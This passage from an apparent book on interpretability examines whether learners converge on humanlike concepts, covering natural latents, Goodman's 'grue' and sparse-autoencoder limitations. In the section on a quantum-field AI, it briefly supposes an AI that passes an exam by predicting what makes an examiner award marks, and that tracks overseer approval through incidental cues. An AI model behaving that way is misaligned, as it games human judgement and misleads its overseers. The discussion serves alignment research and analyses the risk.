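Locating a representation also cannot show whether it is learnable or alien. If people learn to predict when it will be active, that shows it is learnable. No experiment can show as conclusively that it is alien, because a better explanation might still enable people to learn it. The strongest available case would show only that a representation is probably alien. It would combine repeated failures by well-taught people with a specific reason to expect them to fail. For example, the distinction might depend on more variables at once than anyone can follow, even with a diagram or a computer.

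Davidson's point about partial translation applies here. Researchers describe a representation they cannot interpret by comparing it with ones they can. They may find that it is active during certain proofs and certain pieces of music, or that it lies closer to one familiar concept than to another. In a network where nothing was familiar, they could still measure causes and effects, but they would have little basis for deciding which causes were concepts. A claim to have found an alien representation would therefore be most credible in a network whose other representations were already well understood.

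## The argument that different learners form the same concepts

If different learners facing the same world tend to form the same concepts, alien representations are unlikely, and a claim to have found one needs more evidence. Researchers should also expect to find humanlike representations whether or not they look for them. The best-developed argument that learners form the same concepts is the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that we should expect a wide range of learners to form because of how the world is structured.

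In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that the physical world can be summarized, because most details of a system make no difference far away from it. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but the angle it has turned is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. The second claim is that the concepts people use in everyday thought are summaries of this kind. The third is that a wide variety of other learners will form approximately the same concepts.

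Wentworth supports the first claim with an argument from chaos. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, their total energy, their number and the volume of the box stay the same. Any small uncertainty about a ball's position grows with each collision, until an observer can predict only those three quantities, which are the ones that describe a gas.

Wentworth calls the first two claims empirical and the third more mathematical, since he hopes to prove theorems about which learners form which summaries. The third claim is also partly empirical. A theorem could show that every learner that meets certain conditions will form a certain summary, but experiments would still be needed to show whether brains and neural networks meet those conditions. He expects to need experiments even to find the right theorems.

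One of the three claims can also be false while the others are true. If only the second were false, separately trained networks would converge on summaries that people had never formed. These summaries would be natural abstractions and might be good candidates for learnable representations.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem that bears on the third claim. Two learners, Alice and Bob, each build a probabilistic model of the same observations. Each model contains latent variables, which are quantities the learner never observes directly but uses to explain the observations. For example, the temperature of a gas is a latent variable in a model of how its molecules move. Alice and Bob may use quite different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value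 of his could work out the value of hers.

The answer depends on two conditions. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of what the learners observe, such as the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of gas in a container at equilibrium. A latent Λ satisfies mediation if the two parts are independent given Λ:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) · *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).

Someone who already knows the temperature of the gas learns nothing more about one chunk by examining the other, so temperature satisfies mediation. A latent satisfies redundancy if either part alone is enough to determine it:

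*H*(Λ | *X*₁) = 0 and *H*(Λ | *X*₂) = 0.

Here *H* is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about Λ, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about one flip of a fair coin. Temperature satisfies this condition too, at least very nearly, because measuring either chunk gives the same temperature. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both conditions a natural latent.

Many variables satisfy only one of the two conditions, mediation and redundancy. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because the colour is visible in any patch. But it doesn't mediate between neighbouring patches if they also share the line of the frame. The complete state of the first chunk of gas mediates between the two chunks, because someone who knows it can learn nothing more about the first chunk from the second. But it isn't redundant, because nobody could work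 out where every molecule in the first chunk is from the second chunk alone.

The theorem is that if Alice's latent *A* is natural and Bob's latent *B* satisfies mediation, then *B* determines *A*. The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. For any fixed value of *B*, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent. But *A* can be computed from *X*₁ alone and also from *X*₂ alone, and the two results always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so *A* has a single value for each value of *B*.

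Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use all of *X*₁ as his latent, or all of *X*₂, because each mediates. For Alice's latent to be a function of whichever latent Bob chooses, it must be a function of *X*₁ alone and of *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. When Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, and the two differ only in how their values are written down, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

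### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and give the same probabilities to every combination of the two. It also assumes that Bob's latent accounts for everything the parts have in common. Finally, it requires a natural latent for Alice to use, and often none exists. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be computed from either part with the same result, and the parts are independent given that quantity.

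The theorem also guarantees only that Alice's latent can be recovered from Bob's, so Bob's may contain a great deal that Alice's does not. If Alice is a person and Bob is a network, this is a reason to expect that her concept of temperature can be recovered from the network's variables, but not that the network contains nothing else. The theorem does not limit how complicated the translation may be. Bob's latent could be a record of every molecule, which would determine the temperature without containing anything that resembles the concept. Under the definition used in earlier chapters, temperature would then be a representation in the network only if its later computation used temperature.

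Wentworth and Lorell do give an informal reason to expect more than this. Any latent that mediates must contain at least the information in a natural latent. A learner with limited memory that has to predict one part of the world from another will therefore tend to use natural latents. This seems plausible, but the theorem does not prove that real learners economise in this way.

### Two batches of coin flips

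Wentworth and Lorell show that the theorem tolerates some error. It would be of little use otherwise, because exact natural latents are rare. In their example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and starts out regarding every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly.

Redundancy holds only approximately, because a finite batch of flips can't determine the coin's bias exactly. The standard error of an estimate from *n* flips is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the probability of heads. For a nearly fair coin and 1,000 flips, this is about 0.016, so the estimates from the two batches will usually agree to within a few hundredths. With ten flips in each batch, it is about 0.16, so a fair coin can easily give an estimate of 0.4 from the first batch and 0.7 from the second.

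Wentworth and Lorell measure the failure by how much uncertainty remains about which side came up more often in the first batch, given the second batch of 1,000. The average is 0.058 bits. Most of it comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, where the majority could go either way. Such coins make up about 6 per cent of the range, and each contributes up to one bit. By the theorem, the error is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, so the coin's bias determines the majority to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

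For batches of ten flips, with a tie counted as heads, the same calculation leaves about 0.52 bits of uncertainty, so the theorem's limit is 1.04 bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question never carries more than one bit of uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. A more careful proof, which Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise, halves the limits for both batch sizes. This strengthens the result for 1,000 flips, but the limit for ten flips would still be about half a bit.

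The coin and its bias are the same in both cases, but each part of the data reveals more in one case than in the other. If this carries over to networks, different learners should agree most on concepts with evidence throughout the training data. The theorem gives little reason to expect agreement on concepts that rest on a few scattered examples.

### Grue and the choice of a space

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a predicate, "grue", that challenges any claim that the evidence favours one set of concepts. An object is grue if it is green and examined before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits both concepts equally well. But a learner who generalises with "green" expects emeralds first examined after the date to be green, while one who generalises with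 "grue" expects them to be blue.

Whether the definition of a colour word mentions a date depends on which words the learner starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to reject it. A learner who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to mention a date to define "green".

A related problem is that similarity depends on which properties one compares. The previous chapter counted every set of a network site's 256 states as a property. Any two of those states share exactly 2²⁵⁴ such properties, so by that count every pair is equally similar. Some states resemble each other more than others only if one gives some properties more weight. A reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 post about why learners agree, made the same point with colours. Colours that are close together when a computer describes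 them by red, green and blue components may be far apart when it uses hue, saturation and lightness. The reader argued that if concepts are clusters of similar things, natural concepts require a natural space in which to find them.

Defenders of natural abstractions can answer the point about spaces, because mediation and redundancy are conditions on probabilities and do not refer to distance. Relabeling the states of *X*₁ leaves the same latents natural, as long as different states stay distinct. In another reply to the post, a defender described points drawn from two overlapping sources and then distorted so badly that no clusters remained visible. The shortest description of the points would still refer to two sources.

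This answer does not deal with "grue", however. Let *X*₁ be the emeralds examined before the date and *X*₂ the ones examined afterwards. Goodman's two learners give different probabilities to green emeralds first and blue ones later, so they fail the theorem's first assumption. If they agreed on what to expect, the "grue" speaker could easily translate by calling emeralds grue before the date and bleen after it. The theorem therefore applies only to learners who have already solved Goodman's problem in the same way.

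To help ensure that networks generalise as people do, researchers test trained networks on examples not used in training and discard those that predict badly. This removes networks that generalise strangely in ways the tests can detect, but it cannot catch a network that will depart from human expectations only in circumstances nobody has tested.

### Sensors and goals

Critics have also objected that learners agree only if they have similar senses and similar goals, so their agreement may reveal more about the learners than about the world. If one learner watches a scene through a colour camera and another through a black-and-white one, only the first is likely to form a concept of blue.

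One critic illustrates the dependence on goals with a simple game. A player moves around a six-by-six grid of squares, each black or white at random, and changes their colours. One player scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. A program with little memory would probably distinguish the top half from the bottom half if it had the first player's goal, and the rim from the centre if it had the second's. A program with unlimited memory could treat all 36 squares separately and would need neither distinction.

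The example is sound, but it uses a world in which the hypothesis predicts very little. If each square's colour is random and independent of the others, no part of the board carries information about any other part. A natural latent then has nothing to summarise, and the scoring is the only reason to group the squares. In most of the world, parts do carry information about each other. Someone who sees the front half of a dog, for example, can predict a good deal about the back half, whatever their goals.

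Defenders of the hypothesis also reply that the environment contains a limited set of natural abstractions, and that each learner learns the ones it needs. A narrow learner's goals and senses affect which ones it learns, but a learner that has to do many different things will eventually need nearly all of them. People have learned about electrons, which they cannot perceive directly, and about honeybee dances, which rarely matter to their survival.

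This reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If a learner lacks a concept, a defender can say that it was not yet general enough, had the wrong sensors or had no use for the concept. With enough such exceptions, the hypothesis would be only that learners alike in every respect form the same concepts. To keep the hypothesis testable, a defender has to say in advance which concepts a given network should have.

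Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed the research programme at greater length in *Natural Abstractions*. They separated the claim that many learners use similar abstractions from the claim that a particular mathematical description captures those abstractions. Either could be true without the other, since learners might agree for reasons the mathematics misses, or the mathematics might be correct about summaries that few real learners use. They also formally proved several of Wentworth's results and criticised the programme's progress, research methods and relevance to AI safety. The theorem on natural latents came two years later and is an advance because it is robust to error, but its only numerical example is the coin. Wentworth and Lorell discuss the gas only informally and do not test the conditions in a trained network.

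### Agreement without natural concepts

Learners could also agree for reasons that have little to do with which summaries the world favours. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but evolved very similar shapes, because each had to move fast through water without wasting energy. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* uses this convergent evolution as its model for concepts, proposing that learners arrive at the same concept when they face similar pressures in similar surroundings. Their agreement may be real and useful but still disappear when the pressures change. A shark's shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, are shaped very differently.

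The post accepts that some pressures apply to every learner. Computation always uses resources, so every learner has a reason to compress. Describing an apple atom by atom would take around 10²⁵ numbers, but describing it as a single object often takes only a few, such as its position and momentum. The post therefore predicts that even aliens would have arithmetic, geometry and something like the concept of an object. If they also lived at roughly human scale, it predicts they would have categories such as containers, paths and tools. It predicts they would have the concepts of apples, chairs, money and promises only if they studied Earth or learned from human data.

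The post counts natural latents as one of several sources of agreement, but it rejects the inference that a concept is natural because different learners share it. If two similar networks trained on similar data have the same concept, that may be a fact about networks of that kind. The post cites image classifiers as evidence that agreement can be shallow, since they name ordinary pictures as people do but respond very differently to tiny, deliberately chosen changes.

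One reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* doubted that there were two separate hypotheses. The reader argued that wings evolved several times because the laws of physics limit how anything can fly, so the repeated evolution and the physical laws are aspects of the same phenomenon. Another reader argued that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use few resources, are nearly universal.

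Both replies work well for objects and temperatures, where it is easy to name the physical regularity that every learner has to deal with, but less well for promises. The two hypotheses also predict different results when researchers change the training. A natural abstraction should persist when the architecture, data and goal change, as long as the new data still contain evidence of it, while a concept that is only convergent might disappear after any one of those changes. Agreement among even a great many networks that share all three is therefore weak evidence that a concept is natural.

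### Learning from human text

We have reason to expect language models to form familiar concepts whether or not the world favours them, because these models learn by predicting the next word in texts that people wrote. Even if nothing in physics distinguishes promises from other kinds of speech, a character who promises in the first chapter of a novel to come home will still be judged in the last chapter by whether she did. A model that tracks the promise will therefore predict the words of the last chapter better than one that does not.

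The two conditions on natural latents suggest why this effect should be strong. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two large collections of documents by different writers. If both groups of writers use the concept of a promise, a learner could pick it up from either collection. Human concepts may therefore be natural latents of human text, even if they are not natural latents of the physical world. This applies the theorem only informally, but it fits the coin example because common concepts leave traces in very many documents.

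The training text is also theory-laden, much like the reports discussed in the first chapter. Writers describe what they noticed, in the words they had. If a model were trained only on chemistry written before 1770, its training text would describe many experiments with air but would not mention oxygen. *An ontology of representations limits of universality*, an essay sceptical of universal concepts, argues that current systems are converging on the "statistical signature of the human-scale world", as filtered by human instruments and theories.

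If that is right, finding a human concept in a language model is not much evidence that the concept is natural. Two students who give the same answer after reading the same textbook have not confirmed the textbook. But the finding is also less suspicious as an observation. If a researcher reports that a language model represents promises, the model's training already gave us good reason to expect that.

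Some people who train models think the data matter more than anything else. Willison (2024) republished a remark by an OpenAI employee who had trained many generative models. In this person's experience, almost all models trained on the same dataset converge to the same point, whatever their architecture, if they have enough weights and training time. This is an impression of how the models behave, and two models could give the same answers but compute them differently. Direct comparisons of networks' internals are harder to interpret. An EPFL news article, *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), describes a team that questioned what the usual similarity scores mean.

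Human text also contains regularities that no human reader notices, and a model can use any of them that improve its predictions. The argument from text therefore gives good reason to expect human concepts in a language model, but much weaker reason to expect only human concepts.

### Skills that do not come from text

The argument from text may apply less well to skills that a model acquires through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. If the task is to write a program that passes a set of tests, the score depends only on the tests. Training can therefore strengthen a distinction that helps the model write passing programs, even if no programmer has ever drawn it.

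Reinforcement learning may also weaken the agreement between separate training runs. A model trained on text learns from examples written by others, which stay the same whatever the model does. In reinforcement learning, the examples come from the model's own attempts, so early success with one approach leads to more attempts of the same kind. Two runs can therefore settle on different approaches, and each can get stuck with one that is merely good enough. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises a related concern that, with more reinforcement learning, strong optimisation could exploit places where a model's concepts differ from human ones, even if the two agree in most ordinary cases.

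There are also reasons to think that the effect will be limited. Language models usually begin reinforcement learning after long training on text, and reusing the concepts they already have is probably easier than building new ones. Some tasks also have a strong structure of their own. One reader of the post expected different learners to agree closely about a narrow game such as chess, but much less about a game such as *Age of Empires*, where players can build up their world in many different ways. All of this is expectation rather than measurement, but it suggests looking for unfamiliar representations in skills that a model acquired through long reinforcement learning on tasks that people do differently or badly.

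### Olah's conjecture

In 2019 Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, had a conjecture about how concepts change as networks improve. The published account is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019), in which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger warns that he is giving his own interpretation of what Olah believed.

The conjecture is that interpretability falls, rises and falls again as models grow stronger. Very simple models are easy to interpret, since anyone can read the coefficients of a linear regression. Somewhat larger models are harder because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused approximations. As models grow stronger still, their concepts become clearer until performance reaches about human level. Olah suspected that beyond that point their concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

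Hubinger reports evidence for the rise in the curve. Olah had found that stronger networks tended to have clearer concepts, and that InceptionV1, an image classifier, was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. The final fall was a guess about systems that did not yet exist. The whole curve also depends on human judgement, since a concept counts as clear if it looks clear to a person. A network in the middle of the curve might have precise concepts that people mistake for confused ones.

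"Human level" is not a single point either, because a network can be far better than people at one task and worse at another. If the conjecture is right, some of a network's concepts could be past the peak while others have not reached it. The word "alien" is also stronger than the evidence requires. Hubinger himself suspected that the final fall depended on an unaided human doing the interpreting, and thought that a person with enough help from AI might keep up. If so, people could learn many of the concepts beyond the peak.

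### An AI that thinks in quantum fields

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, expects much less agreement than Wentworth. He once wrote that whatever went on inside the language model GPT-3 was very likely "incredibly alien". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that this disagreement is the main source of their different forecasts, and puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about it at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent. He argues that instructions, goals and interpretability would all fail if human concepts had no faithful translation into an AI's own terms.

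The discussion below the post considered a hypothetical AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields, the most basic things in current particle physics. Its model includes all the fields that make up people, but it never reasons about them as people. To pass an exam, it would calculate which pen strokes on the paper would lead the physical system we call an examiner to award full marks. It could do this without using the concept being tested.

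One reader asked why that would matter if the AI's answers were just as good. The reply was that they might be good only while there was somebody to predict. Suppose people train the AI to do what an overseer would approve of, then use it where no overseer is present. Its only guide to what the absent overseer would approve of is whatever arrangement of fields happened to go with approval during training. That arrangement might be the overseer's judgement or the sound waves in a particular room.

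The AI in this example would satisfy the theorem on natural latents, because its record of the fields determines the temperature of every room and so Alice's latent. But the translation might be as long as the simulation, which would make it useless to anyone trying to read the AI's thoughts. The theorem therefore cannot settle the disagreement, and the case for shared concepts has to rest on the argument from limited resources. No physical computer could run such a simulation of the world, and a machine that cannot track every field has to summarise. Those who used the example accepted that the simulation was intractable, and offered it to show what a complete failure of natural abstraction would look like.

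The example is also a poor illustration of an alien concept as the previous chapter defined it. Physicists invented quantum field theory and teach it to students, so each concept in the calculation is familiar. A human reader could not follow the calculation because of its size.

Yudkowsky made a narrower prediction in his reply to the post. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, because electrons are part of the environment it has to predict. He expected less agreement on concepts related to action, and the least on concepts whose boundaries depend on how the thinker's own mind works. His example was "easy to understand". What a person finds easy depends on human memory and attention, and an AI might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. He thought human values were largely concepts of this kind, but guessed that he and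 Wentworth disagreed more about whether anyone could reliably train an AI to pursue an intended goal at all.

Wentworth's hypothesis is strongest for concepts of things in the environment, so his expectations are closer to Yudkowsky's than the toy case suggests. But the argument from text complicates Yudkowsky's prediction. People write constantly about what is easy, tempting or painful, and a language model has to track those concepts to predict what they write. It may therefore have a good representation of what people find easy and a quite different one, or none, of what is easy for the model itself. A researcher who found the first and labelled it "easy to understand" would have described it correctly, but it would be a mistake to assume that the model also used it to judge its own work.

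## Where researchers' concepts enter each method

Every interpretability method requires the researcher to assume something about what the network contains. Some methods need a full list of concepts, while others need only an assumption about the form that features take. A method that requires fewer assumptions can find more unexpected features, but its mistakes are harder to notice because there are no right answers to compare its results with.

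### Methods that start from named concepts

In 2017 David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, a method for labelling the units of an image classifier. It uses a large set of pictures in which people have marked and named objects, parts, textures, materials and colours. For each unit, the researcher finds the areas where the unit is most active and measures how much they overlap with the marked areas. A unit whose active areas overlap enough with the marked lamps gets the label "lamp".

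The method can find only concepts on the list. A unit that matches none of them may respond to something nobody marked or to nothing coherent, and the result looks the same in both cases. A unit that responds to anything with a cap on a stem, including mushrooms and parasols, could match "lamp" best if the list has no better entry. A researcher could expose this mistake by adding pictures with mushrooms and parasols marked and repeating the comparison.

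Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, lets users choose the concepts. To find out whether an image network relies on stripes to recognise zebras, a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The user runs both sets through the network and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations, which yields a direction that represents stripes. The user then calculates, for many zebra pictures, whether moving the activations slightly in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra".

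TCAV therefore tests whether a direction affects the output, which Network Dissection does not. But a linear classifier can find a direction that separates almost any two sets of pictures, even two random ones. A sensible check is to replace the striped pictures with random sets and see whether the effect on "zebra" disappears. This check doesn't catch a badly chosen set. If most of the striped pictures show shirts, the direction may stand for fabric, and only striped pictures without fabric would reveal the mistake.

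### Probes and control tasks

A researcher who trains a probe must also choose the property and label the examples. Researchers have used probes and related methods to recover many properties from language models, including grammatical number, places, dates, sentiment and the truth of statements. Pierucci and colleagues cite one study that recovered the tree structure of sentences from activations with only a linear transformation.

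A probe can be accurate because the activations already separate the property clearly, or because the probe is flexible enough to learn the answers itself. A linear probe that reads 768 activations can fit any yes-or-no labelling of almost any 769 examples, even a meaningless one. Testing the probe on new examples catches this memorisation, but new sentences mostly reuse words from the training examples, so a probe for parts of speech may do well on them just by having learned that "the" is an article and "kitchen" is a noun.

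John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to deal with this problem. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "kitchen" might always get the label 7. Nothing in the network's training would have led it to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have learned them itself. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

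Suppose a complex probe identifies parts of speech with 97 per cent accuracy and the random labels with 92 per cent, a selectivity of only 5 points. A simpler probe that scores 96 and 71 per cent has a selectivity of 25 points, so it is better evidence about the network despite its slightly lower accuracy on parts of speech.

Selectivity does not show that the network uses the property; showing that would take an intervention. Nor does it show that the researcher chose the right property. A probe trained to detect whether a statement is true might instead detect whether people often say it, since the two usually go together. Testing the probe on common misconceptions, which are false but often repeated, would distinguish the two. But a researcher has to think of the alternative before testing it, because a probe only measures how well it can predict the property it was given and cannot identify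 a different one.

### Directions from contrasting prompts

Another common method needs only two sets of prompts, one that brings out a trait and one that does not. The researcher averages the network's activations over each set and subtracts:

*d* = mean(*x* with the trait) − mean(*x* without it),

where *x* is the vector of activations at some layer. Adding *d* to the activations, or removing it, then tests whether the direction affects behaviour. Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are directions of this kind for traits of character. The researchers begin with a description of a recognisable trait in ordinary language and use it to construct the contrast.

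The intervention makes this stronger evidence than an accurate probe. In a study of refusal that Pierucci and colleagues cite, removing one direction substantially reduced how often models refused requests, and adding it made them refuse more. This shows that the direction affects refusal, but researchers can be less sure they have named it correctly, because *d* contains every average difference between the two sets of prompts. If the prompts that bring out flattery are also more cheerful, *d* will include cheerfulness, and adding *d* might produce flattery because of the cheerfulness.

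A researcher can check for this error by writing new prompts that keep the level of cheerfulness constant. If the new direction differs substantially from the old one, the label was wrong or incomplete. Discovering that the network divides the trait differently is harder. Suppose a model flatters some users to please them and agrees with others because it is unsure of the facts, and the network represents these two behaviors separately. Prompts that mix the two cases would produce a single direction, the average of both, which might still work quite well in an intervention.

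### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

An SAE needs neither a list of concepts nor a pair of contrasting prompts, only a large number of activation vectors to rebuild. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, it first computes a list of feature activations *f*(*x*) and then a reconstruction *x̂*:

*f*(*x*) = σ(*W*ᵉⁿᶜ*x* + *b*ᵉⁿᶜ),

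*x̂* = *W*ᵈᵉᶜ*f*(*x*) + *b*ᵈᵉᶜ.

The function σ sets many entries of the list to zero. Each column of *W*ᵈᵉᶜ is a feature's direction, so the reconstruction is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*(*x*)) + α*L*ₐᵤₓ.

The first term is the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstruction. The second penalises reconstructions that use many features, and a larger λ increases the penalty. Some designs use the third term to revive features that no longer activate on any input.

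The formula contains no human concepts, but it has assumptions about features built into it, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi use SAEs as their main example of theory-ladenness. Anyone who uses an SAE assumes that features are linear, meaning that they combine by simple addition, and sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once. Some designs add the assumption that a feature is unimportant when it is only weakly active.

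Some such assumption is unavoidable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a 2019 result by Francesco Locatello and colleagues, who showed that, in general, no method can recover the separate factors behind a set of data without labels or assumptions about their structure. Suppose, for example, that two quantities vary independently and each follows the same bell curve centred on zero. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, also vary independently and follow the same curve, so no amount of data could show which pair was the original. If each quantity is usually zero, however, most of the non-zero points lie along two lines, which show which pair to choose. An SAE relies on sparsity similarly, so it can fail when the network's features are not sparse.

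A TopK SAE builds in an easily overlooked assumption that weak features matter little. Its function σ keeps only the *k* most active features and sets the rest to zero. Suppose *k* is 32 and a faint signal that the user is joking ranks thirty-third. The SAE drops the signal, even if a later layer of the network would have amplified it and changed the reply. Training does little to correct this because the squared error measures only the distance between activations, and a small distance can have a large effect on what the network does. Dropping a feature with an activation of 0.1 adds about 0.01 to the error, while dropping one with an activation of 10 adds about 100.

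These assumptions concern form, so they do not obviously favour human concepts over others, but researchers chose them with people in mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers may choose an assumption because it is probably true of the data or because it leads to structures that people can understand more easily. For example, a short list of active features is easier to read than a long one, whether or not the network works with short lists.

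### How the design decides which shapes it can find

Choosing a type of SAE brings in further assumptions, which Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out for three common designs in *Projecting Assumptions*. They looked at the set of activation vectors for which a given feature is active. This set is everything on one side of a flat boundary in both a ReLU SAE, which sets negative values to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE, which sets everything below a learned threshold to zero. Both designs therefore suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else.

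Suppose a network used small, medium and large activations along one direction to represent three different concepts. Each feature in a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, and any side that contains the medium activations also contains the small or the large ones, so no feature could pick out the middle concept alone. Hindupur and colleagues cite "onion" features, whose meaning depends on their size, as evidence that networks sometimes do something like this.

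A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the most active features for each input. This competition gives features more flexible boundaries and suits concepts that differ in angle. But fixing the number also builds in the assumption that every concept takes up the same number of dimensions. Truth may need only one dimension, while the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, need at least two.

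Hindupur and colleagues tested the three SAE designs on artificial data and on activations from real models. The SAEs systematically missed concepts that didn't fit the assumptions built into them. The team then built another design, SpaDE, which allows for curved boundaries and for concepts of different dimensions, and it found concepts the others had missed. They advise matching the SAE to the way the network arranges its concepts. This advice is sound but hard to follow because, as they admit, nobody has a complete account of that arrangement, and researchers often use an SAE to learn about it.

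Even the standard of success depends on the shape researchers assume concepts have. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes methods that treat concepts as directions from those that treat them as points. If concepts are directions, an SAE has captured the circle of weekdays once a fixed group of its features spans the plane containing the circle. If they are points, the features must mark enough places around the circle to reproduce its shape.

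A feature that forms one side of the plane might respond strongly to Tuesday, less to Monday and Wednesday, and not at all to Friday. On its own, it would look like a strange concept, though the group of features it belongs to represents the days of the week. An SAE with the wrong assumptions could therefore make a familiar representation look alien, or the reverse.

### Training the same SAE twice

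If an SAE finds the features that a network really uses, training it again should produce much the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small research language model. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer, using the same text of about eight billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the same order. The only difference was the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights.

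Paulo and Belrose then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the average similarity of the pairs was as high as possible. They did this once for the directions that detect features and once for the directions that rebuild activations. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and its similarity to the partner was at least 0.7 on a scale where identical directions score 1.

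Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained from different random seeds shared only 42 per cent of their features. After seven more SAEs were added to the comparison, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two larger SAEs, each with about 131,000 features and trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared 30 per cent.

These percentages depend on the SAE as well as the network. The overlap fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used smaller ReLU SAEs had found more than 90 per cent of features in common. Another group had matched features between SAEs trained on neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2, but Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had started all of these SAEs from the same seed, which might explain the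 agreement.

Unshared features are not necessarily artefacts. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The other SAE may have divided the same information differently, perhaps with one feature for legal citations and another for abbreviations. If so, both descriptions could be accurate, but neither would be the single correct list of the network's features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up activations rather than an exhaustive and universal list.

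The result also makes a missing feature weaker evidence that the model lacks a concept, because a safety researcher who finds no feature for deception in one SAE might have found one with another seed. Finding a feature with every seed shows that it doesn't depend on a particular seed, but it doesn't rule out errors introduced by the design that the SAEs share.

### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

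In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs would also find readable features in a network that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In another they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for individual tokens, and randomised the rest. They also used the models as they were before training. As a control, they gave every token in the trained models a new random vector each time it appeared, so the input had no consistent meaning.

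For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 features and had a language model write a label for each from examples of text that activated it. They then marked tokens in other examples and asked the model to use the label to judge which markings were correct. If the model did this well, the label accurately described when the feature was active.

In many settings, labels for the randomised networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. The control scored close to chance, so the test could produce low scores. The test also separated trained networks from random ones better among the smallest models. A separate study of chess games found that SAEs recovered much more from trained networks than from random ones.

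The probable explanation is that text is already sparse, since any particular word or topic appears in only a small part of it, and random weights can preserve this sparsity. Suppose the input is *x* = *Dz* + ε, where *z* is a list of features of the text, most of them zero, *D* turns the list into a vector, and ε is noise. A layer that multiplies its input by a random matrix *W* produces

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *W*ε.

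The directions have changed from *D* to *WD*, but the sparse list *z* is the same, so an SAE may be able to recover *z* even though the network contributed nothing to it. Real layers also include non-linear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small artificial examples that random layers with such a step also produced sparse-looking outputs. They leave open how much of their main result this explains.

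SAE features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the average label score doesn't show this difference, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks.

A label such as "percentage signs" may thus describe a feature perfectly but provide information only about the text. Before attributing the feature to the network, a researcher should check that it disappears when the weights are random and that changing it affects the output. The second check is necessary even for trained networks. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments with artificial languages in which SAE features tracked understandable properties of the input but had little effect on the network's computation.

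### Changing the size of the dictionary

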